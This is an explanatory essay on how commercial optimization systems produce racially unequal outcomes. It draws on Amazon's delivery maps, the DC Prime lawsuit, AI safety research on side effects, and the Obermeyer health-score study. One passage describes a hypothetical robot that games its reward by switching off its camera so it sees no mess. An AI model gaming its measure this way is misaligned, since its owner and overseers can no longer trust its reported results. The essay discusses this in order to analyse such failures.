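# Unequal side effects of AI systems that pursue commercial objectives

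## Side effects, neutral objectives and Amazon's delivery map

Companies use AI systems to decide where to deliver, whom to lend to, what to charge and which advertisement to show. Each system optimizes a quantity its owner chose, such as orders, clicks or profit. That quantity rarely appears to involve race, sex or neighborhood, but the results can still differ along those lines. Two bodies of work that developed mostly separately bear on this problem. AI safety researchers study side effects, which are changes a system causes while pursuing a goal that doesn't account for them. Discrimination law and the related research on algorithmic fairness concern unequal results and which of them are wrongful.

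Amazon's same-day delivery service in the United States is an early and well-documented case of unequal side effects. The technology was ordinary, and the outcome was a map that outsiders could compare with census data.

### The map of 2016

In 2015 Amazon began offering free same-day delivery on orders above $35 to members of Prime, its subscription program, which then cost $99 a year. The service opened in 12 metropolitan areas and had spread to 27 by April 2016, according to *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury* (Darrow, 2016). In many of those areas it covered only some ZIP codes (postal districts). Same-day parcels could not travel by ordinary mail, so Amazon relied on its own drivers and local couriers, and people or software had to choose where to send them. *Is Amazon Prime Too White?* (Brueck, 2016) lists the company's criteria: distance to the nearest fulfillment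 center (the warehouse that ships the goods), local demand, the number of Prime members in the area, and the ability of carriers to deliver until 9 p.m. every day, including Sundays. According to the technology news site GeekWire, a spokesman said Amazon looked first at ZIP codes with a high concentration of Prime members.

Two Bloomberg journalists, David Ingold and Spencer Soper, found the racial pattern by accident. In November 2015 they were preparing a holiday shopping story and wanted to know how many people the service reached. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes their method. Amazon's website let shoppers check one ZIP code at a time, but the page's source code contained the whole list, and the journalists copied it. Ingold then laid the delivery boundaries over race data from the US Census Bureau's American Community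 Survey and calculated what share of each group lived inside them. The survey's individual estimates have wide margins of error (one small area of Chicago had an estimated 687 Black residents, plus or minus 389), but such errors largely cancel out over a whole city and could hardly have produced gaps as large as the ones Bloomberg published on April 21, 2016.

In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a ZIP code with same-day service. In New York, Amazon offered the service throughout Manhattan, Staten Island and Brooklyn, but not in the Bronx or some majority-Black parts of Queens. In Boston, it served none of the three ZIP codes that make up Roxbury, a central neighborhood that was about 59 percent Black and 15 percent white, but served every ZIP code bordering them.

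Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury* quoted a reply from Craig Berman, Amazon's vice president for global communications: "Demographics play no role in it. Zero." Berman called Roxbury an anomaly. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016) reported a fuller explanation, that an excluded ZIP code typically had too few Prime members to justify sending delivery vans, and that service would expand there if more neighbors joined.

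Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race, and the company's explanation may well be true. Distance to a warehouse cannot by itself explain why Amazon excluded an area in the middle of a city it served. Low income cannot be a general explanation either, because household incomes in some excluded areas were as high as in areas that Amazon covered, or higher. A low density of Prime members could explain both facts, but only Amazon could show that it did. The company declined to give Bloomberg data on where its members and warehouses were, so although the maps firmly establish the gap in coverage, the only evidence for its cause is Amazon's word.

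The gap did not appear everywhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Amazon same-day delivery service racist?* quotes Rafi Letzter of the website Tech Insider, who named Los Angeles as a city where Amazon delivered "just about everywhere" and served more Black customers than white. His claim about customers deserves little weight because it is secondhand, comes without figures and seems to rest on the mistaken belief that Los Angeles is majority Black. His point about coverage is more useful. A service that reaches everyone in a city leaves no gap between groups, while the gap in a partly covered city depends on who lives in the areas left out. The same criteria could thus produce a two-to-one difference in segregated Atlanta, where the service stopped short of the mostly Black south of the city, and almost none in Los Angeles.

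Amazon changed course within days. On April 26 Boston's mayor, Martin Walsh, announced that the company would serve all of the city's neighborhoods, about three hours after his own office had said that Amazon would not budge. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts had written to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, the same day. By May 6 the company had also promised service to Chicago's South Side and the Bronx. The Verge's *Amazon same day delivery racial bias pledge* quotes a broader commitment to extend the service to every ZIP code in Amazon's 27 cities, and to open in no new region until the company had a carrier for every ZIP code there. The second promise has a drawback, since everyone in a new region must wait until Amazon can serve the hardest ZIP code to reach. The speed of the reversal also bears on the original explanation, because Amazon could evidently have served Roxbury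 all along but had preferred not to pay what it would cost.

### What the terms mean here

A system's objective is the quantity it is built or told to maximize. Amazon never published a formula for its delivery map, but the criteria suggest an objective something like the number of same-day orders it could fill at an acceptable cost. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a language model with a web browser and a budget, or a delivery planner. It remains unclear how much of the 2016 map a program drew and how much employees drew, but the distinction matters little here. Sorelle Friedler, a Haverford College computer scientist quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, attributed the problem to trying to represent a neighborhood by a few variables in a spreadsheet, and a person can do that as easily as software can.

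Amazon's criteria were facially neutral, meaning that they did not mention any protected group (people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment). But they did include a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. Amazon deliberately used the number of Prime members in a ZIP code as a proxy for future orders. In a city where white and Black residents live in different districts and most members live in the white ones, that number is also a proxy for race, even if nobody intended it. Nearly every case of this kind involves both proxies chosen by design and proxies that arise from correlation.

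A side effect is a change that an agent causes and that its objective neither rewards nor penalizes. The racial makeup of the delivery area is an example, because a count of orders does not depend on it. A side effect is disparate when its harms, or the benefits that go missing, fall more heavily on one group than on another. Such an effect can be almost invisible to the system's owner. In Chicago, according to Darrow, the service covered about 2.2 million people and left out about half a million on the predominantly Black South Side. Scored on people reached, the service would get roughly four out of five, whichever half million it left out. But Darrow notes that the poor neighborhoods outside the boundary tended to have few grocery stores and that many residents had no car, so fast delivery would have been worth more there than in places that already had it.

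Economists use a related word, externality, for a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the decision. JD Nelson, a Roxbury resident who had been a Prime member for three years, complained to Bloomberg that people a 15-minute walk away got a service that Nelson did not. Nelson paid the same fee as they did. Nelson had no part in drawing the boundary, and in that respect was much like the textbook bystander who lives downwind of a factory, although Nelson, unlike the bystander, was a customer.

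People accused Amazon of two kinds of discrimination that the law distinguishes. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, means that a neutral practice burdens one protected group more than others. Berman's "zero" addresses only the first charge, because a practice can have a disparate impact even if nobody considered race. (A gap alone does not make a practice unlawful. Courts also consider the business reason and the alternatives.) Much of the argument in 2016 did not separate the two. MIT Technology Review's headline alluded to redlining, the twentieth-century practice by which American lenders marked off Black neighborhoods and refused them mortgages. That was disparate treatment. The magazine itself made a milder comparison, to Google, which had met similar criticism a few years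 earlier for rolling out its fast internet service, Google Fiber, only in neighborhoods with enough demand. Google later announced plans to connect a number of public housing projects. If discrimination law covers that kind of demand threshold at all, it does so as disparate impact.

### Side effects in AI safety research

The term "side effect" has a more exact meaning in AI safety, which most later work takes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior of machine learning systems. In its running example, a designer wants a robot to move a box across a room and rewards it only for that. If knocking over a vase of water in its path makes the trip even slightly faster, the robot will probably do so.

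The system in this example can break the vase without malfunctioning. Suppose that the careful route earns 100 points and the careless one 100.1. A system that maximizes points takes the careless route, however valuable the vase is, because the points don't include the vase's value. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" toward the rest. *Concrete Problems* counts this among the faults that remain even with perfect learning and infinite data. The same applies to delivery. A better forecast of orders in Roxbury would have made Amazon's planning more accurate, but if the forecast was low, it would not have added Roxbury to the delivery area.

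The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an agent could do many other kinds of damage in a real room (the paper mentions shorted sockets and damaged walls), and nobody can list them all in advance. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a later guide to the field, describes side effects as things an AI does "by accident or indifference". It concludes that to avoid them, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it relative to its objective, including the things to which its reward gives no weight. Amodei and colleagues hoped for a less demanding solution. Furniture is worth leaving upright whatever the task, so a general penalty on changing the environment might carry over from one task to another. Much subsequent research has tried to build one.

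The hope rests on the paper's expectation that side effects will be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. This is reasonable for an office with a vase in it, since somebody put the vase there. It is much less reasonable for a racially segregated city, because the preferences that shaped it were not those of everyone who lives there. Amazon's launch also left Roxbury's Prime members with the free two-day shipping they already had, while the districts around them got something better. Whether that counts as an effect on Roxbury depends on what one compares it with, and a penalty on disturbance could easily miss it.

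In a passage on settings with several agents, *Concrete Problems* describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for what people really care about, which is "avoiding negative externalities." It adds, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Whether breaking a vase is a harm therefore depends on whose vase it was and what they thought of it. On this view, a system should understand the interests of everyone its actions affect and avoid damaging those interests, though the paper concedes that practical systems in 2016 were a long way from doing so. The paper does not address how the harm is distributed. By a simple count of the people harmed, two delivery maps that leave out equal numbers of people are equally harmful, even if one leaves out a cross-section of the city and the other leaves out its Black neighborhoods.

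That omission was partly a choice of subject. *Concrete Problems* lists fairness in its introduction, along with privacy, security and economic effects, as a concern that deserves work but falls outside its focus on accidents. The division made sense for a research agenda, but Amazon's map shows how hard it is to maintain in practice. The system pursued a narrow objective that gave no weight to who got served.

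*Concrete Problems* also distinguishes side effects from reward hacking, in which the flaw lies in how the goal is measured. For example, if a designer who wants a clean office rewards a robot for seeing no mess, the robot can get a perfect score by switching off its camera while the office stays filthy. One way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether the owner got what they wanted. The robot's owner did not, and has every reason to fix the measure. Amazon, as far as anyone knows, did get what it wanted from its map, which was vans running where orders were concentrated, and other people lost out. Competition and self-interest tend to correct a measure that fails the owner, but they put much less pressure on the owner to fix a side effect they never feel. In the Boston case, that pressure came from a news story, a mayor and a senator.

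### Deliberate exclusion in Washington

Sometimes a company deliberately gives a particular place worse service. In June 2022, Amazon stopped sending its own branded trucks to two Washington ZIP codes, 20019 and 20020, and left Prime deliveries there to outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service. Both ZIP codes lie east of the Anacostia River, and ABC News' *Lawsuit* describes both as predominantly Black.

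Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of the District of Columbia, sued Amazon in December 2024. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, reports that more than 72 percent of Prime packages in the two ZIP codes arrived within two days of checkout in 2021. In 2023 the share was 25 percent in one and 24 percent in the other, while for the District as a whole it had risen above 74 percent. The roughly 48,000 Prime members in the two ZIP codes kept paying the full price.

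An Amazon spokesperson called the exclusion a "deliberate choice" made for the "sole reason of protecting the safety of drivers," and denied that the company's practices were discriminatory or deceptive. The danger to drivers was real. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits* (2024) cites a company source who said drivers had suffered carjackings and armed robberies in Wards 7 and 8, the city districts that contain the two ZIP codes, and reports that carjackings there doubled in 2023. That increase came after Amazon's June 2022 decision, so it cannot have prompted the exclusion, but it may help explain why Amazon kept it in place.

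According to the attorney general, Amazon knew that the outside carriers were often slower and accepted the delay, so the slow deliveries were not a side effect of a planner that ignored the two ZIP codes. But the attorney general's announcement does not accuse Amazon of choosing the ZIP codes because of who lived in them, and a rule about robberies is as neutral on its face as a rule about Prime members. On the public record, Amazon deliberately treated the two ZIP codes differently, and a racial group bore the burden as a result. Proving disparate treatment would require evidence beyond a map, because a map does not show why Amazon chose those ZIP codes.

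Schwalb did not try to prove it and instead sued under consumer protection law. According to the announcement, companies may change their operations to protect employees, as long as they tell customers how the service will suffer. The suit alleged that Amazon had not told existing or new members, and that its representatives had told people who complained that the slow deliveries were "never on purpose."

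Prime subscribers made a similar claim in a proposed class action in federal court in Washington State. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that they too objected to Amazon's silence after it withdrew delivery vans from their ZIP codes. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Prime Two-Day Delivery Deception Consumer Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Kymberly Evanson dismissed the case on March 6, 2026, finding that the subscribers had not shown that Amazon promised frequent two-day delivery, but allowed them to amend their complaint.

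The District and Amazon settled the case on October 1, 2026, as Rajaee (2026) reported that day in *Amazon to pay $8.25M to settle DC lawsuit over Prime deliveries*. According to the attorney general's statement, which Prince Of Petworth (2026) reproduced in *DC AG* on the Washington news site PoPville, Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees, nearly half of what the affected members paid during the exclusion, and pay the District $1 million in penalties. Amazon had already resumed full service to the two wards in April 2026. The agreement allows for the possibility that Amazon will exclude ZIP codes again, and its safeguards in that case concern what customers know when they decide whether to pay for Prime.

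## How an objective that mentions no group comes to sort people by group

A system that maximizes orders, clicks or profit can divide people by race even if nobody wants it to. The argument for this rests on three premises:

1. The objective gives no weight to who gains or who loses.
2. Something that raises the objective is correlated with group membership, often because of past exclusion.
3. The system is free to act on that correlation.

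If all three conditions hold, outcomes will tend to divide by group, though they may not. The result depends on who falls on each side of the system's cutoff, and a correlation that is strong across a whole city may be weak near that cutoff.

### Ten districts and room for five

An invented city has ten districts of 1,000 people each. A firm can offer fast delivery in only five of them. It expects 240, 230, 220, 210, 200, 196, 150, 140, 120 and 110 orders from districts one to ten, respectively. Districts six, nine and ten are 90 percent Black, and the other seven are 10 percent Black. Everyone else is white, so the city has 3,400 Black and 6,600 white residents.

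The firm's planning software uses only the order forecasts. It picks the five districts with the highest forecasts, which include 500 of the Black residents and 4,500 of the white ones. No other choice of five districts would reach fewer Black residents.

| Districts served | Expected orders | Black residents reached | White residents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1,100 | 14.7% | 68.2% |
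| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1,096 | 38.2% | 56.1% |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 | 1,006 | 61.8% | 43.9% |

Replacing the fifth district with the sixth loses 4 orders out of 1,100, less than 0.4 percent, and shrinks the racial gap from 53 percentage points to 18. Software that maximizes orders will never make that swap, because its objective gives no weight to the 35-point reduction in the gap.

The swap loses few orders only because the two districts are nearly tied. Also replacing the fourth district with the ninth would lose another 90 orders and open an 18-point gap in the other direction. The example shows that a system that gives no weight to the gap will produce a very large one for a very small gain, but not that gaps can usually be closed with so small a loss.

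### Testing the premises

*Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) describes an institution that knows the net benefit of selecting each person and wants the largest total. It selects everyone whose net benefit is positive. The gap between two groups' selection rates then equals the difference between the shares of their members who are profitable to select, regardless of the institution's attitude to either group.

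They then subtract a penalty for the gap from the institution's total. The penalty changes the policy only when narrowing the gap would reduce the penalty by more than it reduces that total. In the ten-district city, the penalty must reach just over 0.11 orders per percentage point of gap before the map changes.

The premise of correlation depends on where people live. If the 3,400 Black residents were spread evenly over the ten districts, any five would reach half of each group, regardless of the forecasts. Past exclusion is a common reason for uneven settlement, but a correlation can also arise without it. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models groups that start out equal and compete for limited places under a fair, merit-based rule. Lasting gaps can still emerge in the model, because chance gives one group an early lead and social networks pass the advantage to the next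 generation.

The firm's freedom to act on the correlation is the easiest premise for regulators and companies to remove. A duty to serve the whole city would remove it, as Amazon's promise of full coverage did. More capacity weakens it, because with room for six districts the firm would add the sixth and nearly halve the gap. But the argument doesn't depend on a shortage of vans. Montaseri and Gohari's institution has no limit on how many it can select and stops when selecting more no longer benefits it, and a firm with unlimited vans would do the same.

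### Why deleting the protected trait does not help

The software in the ten-district city never had data on race, so there is none to delete. The same problem is harder to see in systems that learn from detailed personal records. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry the same information as a protected trait. It distinguishes a simple proxy, a single feature linked to the trait, from a complex proxy, a set of features linked to it in combination. A reviewer who checks features one at a time could miss a complex proxy.

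Deleting a protected trait from a data set can leave very different amounts of information about it in the other features. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the trait from all the other features. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for sex in a well-known set of US census records, 0.998 in a collection of chest X-rays, and only 0.69 for race in Compas, a data set about repeat offending. Deleting the trait would therefore do almost nothing to hide it in the X-rays, though it would help more in Compas.

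A firm could delete the proxies too, but it needs the information in some of them. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the target solely through its association with a group. The order forecasts in the ten-district city are not proxies for race under this definition, because they predict orders among Black and white customers alike, but they still split the city by race. Banning only proxies that meet the definition would therefore not change the map. If the ban covered everything correlated with race, the firm would have no way to plan.

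### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically an objective that omits some of what a human cares about. The human cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but can write only some of them into the objective of a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

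If the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute must end up at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. The system's optimum is then about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their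 simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, so an early reviewer would have judged the system a success.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the human worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the objective must have a low enough minimum value. If the omitted attributes cannot fall far, leaving them out may do little harm.

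Applying the model to unequal outcomes takes care because it contains only one human, whose preferences define what counts as a loss. The paper leaves combining several people's preferences to future work. A firm that does not care about a racial gap loses nothing by omitting it from the objective, and by the model's standard its system is perfectly aligned. But the proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimum values relies only on the objective and the shared limit, not on the human's preferences, so it applies equally to things that customers or neighbors value and things the owner values.

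The model's assumption that every omitted attribute competes with the objective for resources carries over less well. Service to Black residents does not always compete with the objective, because Black customers place orders too. If the forecast for the sixth district had been 201 instead of 196, the software would have served it under the same objective. Omitting a group from the objective leaves it unprotected, but whether the group loses depends on how membership in it correlates with what the objective rewards.

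### Four routes to a gap

The forecast of 196 orders for the sixth district could have come about in several ways, which call for different remedies.

**Correlated inputs.** The forecast may be right. Perhaps fewer residents of the sixth district have joined the firm's subscription program, and they would order slightly less. The data would then be accurate but correlated with race. Sometimes the organization's choice of data creates the correlation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer who cannot assess every applicant fully and looks for degrees from famous, expensive universities, where some racial groups are rare. Another feature might have predicted good work equally well with a smaller gap between racial groups.

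**A mismeasured target.** The forecast may also be wrong because the system learned to predict the wrong thing. Suppose it predicts future orders from past ones, and people in the sixth district stopped ordering because delivery was slow. Their past orders then understate what they would buy if delivery were fast.

Ceccon and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by corrupting the training data in seven data sets and measuring the results on untouched data. Their main measure was the gap between groups in how often a model recognizes people who truly belong in the favorable category. For models that predict high income, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with the original data. Relabeling one in five high-earning women as low earners raised it to 0.21. Removing 80 percent of the women, but leaving the labels alone, raised it only to 0.09. Removing women did as much damage as the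 false labels only when every woman was removed.

The damage also depended on how well other features served as proxies for race. In the two data sets where those proxies were weakest, even relabeling every favorable case in the disadvantaged group made no significant difference. The features gave the model little information about whose labels were wrong, so the error spread to both groups. The errors were artificial, and the "untouched" data had its own biases, but the comparison suggests that auditors should check what the labels mean before they count how many people of each group are in the data.

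A small error in the target can have a large effect on behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which a system earns a large reward for reaching a goal and must then wait a long time to earn more. If the designer mistakenly assigns one-twentieth of that reward to an intermediate stage, the system earns the most by staying there permanently. The ten-district city is similarly sensitive, since an error of five orders in one forecast is enough to redraw the map.

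Two groups with equal demand can be treated differently if one costs more to reach. Suppose that the fifth and sixth districts would each place 200 orders, that each order earns $5 before delivery, and that delivery costs $2 in the fifth and $3 in the sixth. The fifth district yields $600 and the sixth $400, so the sixth would need 300 orders to match the fifth. Montaseri and Gohari's formula covers this case because it uses net benefit, which means that two equally eager groups can have different selection rates if one is more expensive to serve. Two of Amazon's delivery criteria, distance and courier hours, were costs of this kind. In advertising, a company's rivals can create the cost, because a campaign that seeks the cheapest clicks will shift away from whichever sex other advertisers pay more to reach. Better data will not fix this kind of gap, so somebody has to either pay the extra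 cost or accept the unequal result.

**Feedback.** Finally, the forecast for the sixth district may be low because the firm did not serve it before.

### Feedback and delayed effects

Suppose that fast delivery raises a district's orders by 10 percent a year. The fifth district goes from 200 orders to 220 after one year and 242 after two, while the unserved sixth stays at 196. The difference between them grows from 4 orders to 24 and then 46. Swapping the districts would have reduced the firm's orders by less than 0.4 percent at the start, but after two years it would reduce them by about 3.5 percent.

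If the firm had started with the sixth district instead, the same loop would have given that district about 237 orders after two years, against 200 in the fifth, and the software would now favor the opposite choice. In either case, an analyst who saw only the later figures would find a sound business reason for the resulting map.

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) compares the growth of bias to compound interest. In its toy model, biased decisions produce biased data for the next generation of systems, and each round multiplies the bias by a constant factor. The comparison is useful as a warning, but growth at a constant rate cannot continue for long, and real feedback loops can level off or correct themselves.

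Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by what a decision changes:

- **Who takes part.** People whom a speech recognition product understands badly stop using it.
- **What people are like.** News recommendations shift their readers' opinions.
- **How people appear in the data.** Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score.
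- **The outcome itself.** A high interest rate, charged because a borrower looks risky, makes default more likely.
- **What the system learns next.** A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

One study simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups, one of which was less interested on average in a particular item. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and the newcomers who replaced them came from each group in proportion to its current size. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and then stayed near that level. In another simulation, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, but the feedback corrected the error because the system kept receiving accurate new information about that group. This suggests that a practical test of whether a loop will correct a mistake is whether the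 system keeps getting evidence about the people the mistake harms. A district without fast delivery, for example, produces no evidence about what its residents would order if they had it.

Much of the research on such loops concerns policing, where more patrols lead to more recorded crime, which then attracts more patrols. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. In a 2016 simulation, Lum and Isaac found that prediction software applied to drug crime in Oakland would repeatedly send police to low-income and minority neighborhoods. In 2022, Chapman and colleagues gave similar software completely random crime data and sent police to the ten highest-ranked areas. Clear hotspots appeared within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues point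 out that the limit of ten areas may have contributed, since some areas must miss out even if all are equal.

In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, predictive software was on average both more accurate and less biased than the older method of sending officers to past hotspots, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, it shifted toward more policing of white neighborhoods. Although the simulations do not record what any police force did, they show that the direction of a feedback loop depends on the city and its data, and that a short trial can favor a system that would do worse over several years.

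Attempts to close a gap between groups can also have delayed effects. Montaseri and Gohari describe a two-stage model by Liu and colleagues (2018), in which a decision about a person later changes the qualification it relied on, such as a credit score. In that model, requiring equal selection rates can widen the gap. This could happen in lending, because a borrower who cannot repay a loan ends up with a lower score. In their own model, Montaseri and Gohari find that a penalty on disparity can sometimes stop two groups from converging when they otherwise would, though they also identify conditions that prevent this. Jabbari and Wang (2026) are more hopeful in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. In their model, simple investment policies eliminate long-term gaps with little loss to the decision-maker. The long-term effect therefore depends largely on whether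 selection leaves people better qualified than before.

### When better data narrows a gap

More data helps with some causes of a gap in error rates between two groups, but not with others. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split this gap into three parts. Variance is error from learning on a limited sample, and more examples reduce it. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error from a model too simple to fit a group, and a more flexible model reduces it. Noise is what remains unpredictable from the available information, and only new kinds of information reduce it.

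Researchers trained a model on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training data from 1,000 records to 10,000 cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40 percent. The researchers estimated that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in this error, and a gap of 8 points in the opposite error, mistaking low earners for high earners. In executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women but only 16 percent of high-earning men. The records were probably a better guide to managers' pay for men than for women. If so, more of the same records would not help, but dividing job types more finely might.

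Credit scores have a similar limit. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that scores predict default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. Better modeling barely helped. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. But people build credit files by borrowing, so past refusals explain part of the missing data.

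Adding data about a disadvantaged group can widen the gap between groups if the labels are wrong. When Ceccon and colleagues mislabeled one in five favorable cases in the disadvantaged group, leaving that group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it in six of eight tests, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The effect of better information on a group also depends on what decision-makers believed before they had it. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, study employers who pay workers according to their expected productivity. Suppose that half the workers in each of two groups produce 1 unit and the rest produce nothing. If employers know nothing about individuals and wrongly believe that 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other are productive, they pay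 members of the first group 0.4 each and members of the second 0.6. With perfect information, average pay in both groups becomes 0.5 and the gap closes. But if employers underestimate both groups equally and a new test reveals workers' productivity in only one of them, a gap opens. Escudé and colleagues show that even information about both groups is guaranteed to narrow a pay gap only under stringent conditions.

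*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) presents a related model in which groups whose qualifications are harder to assess have lower approval rates. More precise signals therefore help these groups on average. But the gains go to the strongest applicants and the weakest lose, which can increase inequality among individuals.

Where places are scarce, better prediction can itself widen the gap. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study systems that rank people and select only those above a cutoff. They derive the relation

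D ∝ exp(t · ρ · Δ)

for high cutoffs. D is the ratio between two groups' chances of selection, t is the cutoff, ρ is the accuracy of the ranking from 0 to 1, and Δ is the difference between the groups' true averages. Because the three quantities multiply inside an exponential, an improvement in accuracy that hardly matters when places are plentiful can matter a great deal when they are scarce.

In their simulation, the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart, and there is one place for every twenty people. With perfect accuracy, 7.4 percent of the higher-scoring group and 2.6 percent of the lower-scoring group get a place. With an accuracy of 0.2, the model implies about 5.5 and 4.5 percent. The gap is smaller because a less accurate ranking is closer to a lottery, which would give both groups the same chance. They found the same pattern in Canadian child welfare cases and US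 breast cancer records when they added artificial noise to the risk scores.

The result depends partly on measuring the gap as a ratio. If half of everyone gets a place, the model's figures are about 60 and 40 percent, which is a smaller ratio than 7.4 to 2.6 but a much larger difference in percentage points. A wider gap is also not always harmful. In the cancer records, Black patients had the higher predicted risk of death, so a more accurate ranking would give more of them priority for treatment. Moon and colleagues have not tested the effect in commercial markets.

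It does apply to the near-tie in the ten-district city. A perfect forecast puts the fifth district ahead of the sixth every time. If each forecast had a random error with a standard deviation of 20 orders, the sixth would come out ahead about 44 percent of the time. Moon and colleagues suggest adding some randomness on purpose, by treating cases with similar scores as equal and drawing lots among them. If the firm tossed a coin between the two districts each year, it would at first lose two orders a year on average. In the years when the sixth district won, the firm would learn what its residents order when they have the service.

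## Health scores, loans and prices

Hospitals, lenders and retailers use systems that resemble the planner in the ten-district city. Researchers have tried to measure how these systems treat different groups, and their success has depended largely on access to data. For one health care tool and one lending platform, they obtained the system's input data and records of what happened to people afterwards. Studies of prices have mostly had to work without such access, and their evidence is weaker.

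### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital with their medical records from 2013 to 2015.

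The tool was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. It used insurance claims and did not use race. For the program, the hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for automatic selection. At the cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

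However, the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The gap in health arose because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients in the sample cost 12 percent more than white patients overall, but they had 58 percent more active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient had insurance, so the researchers suggest that other barriers contributed, such as transportation, work and child care, as well as distrust and bias in dealings between Black patients and their doctors.

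This gap is an example of the mismeasured target, one of the four routes to a gap. A more accurate forecast of cost would have reproduced it, and an auditor who checked only the forecasts' accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data and changed only what each one predicted. None of them used race.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
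|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which a hospital that mainly wants to save money might consider a drawback. But these programs reduce costs mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, so avoidable cost is a sensible target even for such a hospital.

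The paper also reports a much larger increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, in a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They measured health by the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. The simulated increase therefore measures how far the original scores were from an equal standard of health, not what relabeling achieved in practice, which the table reports.

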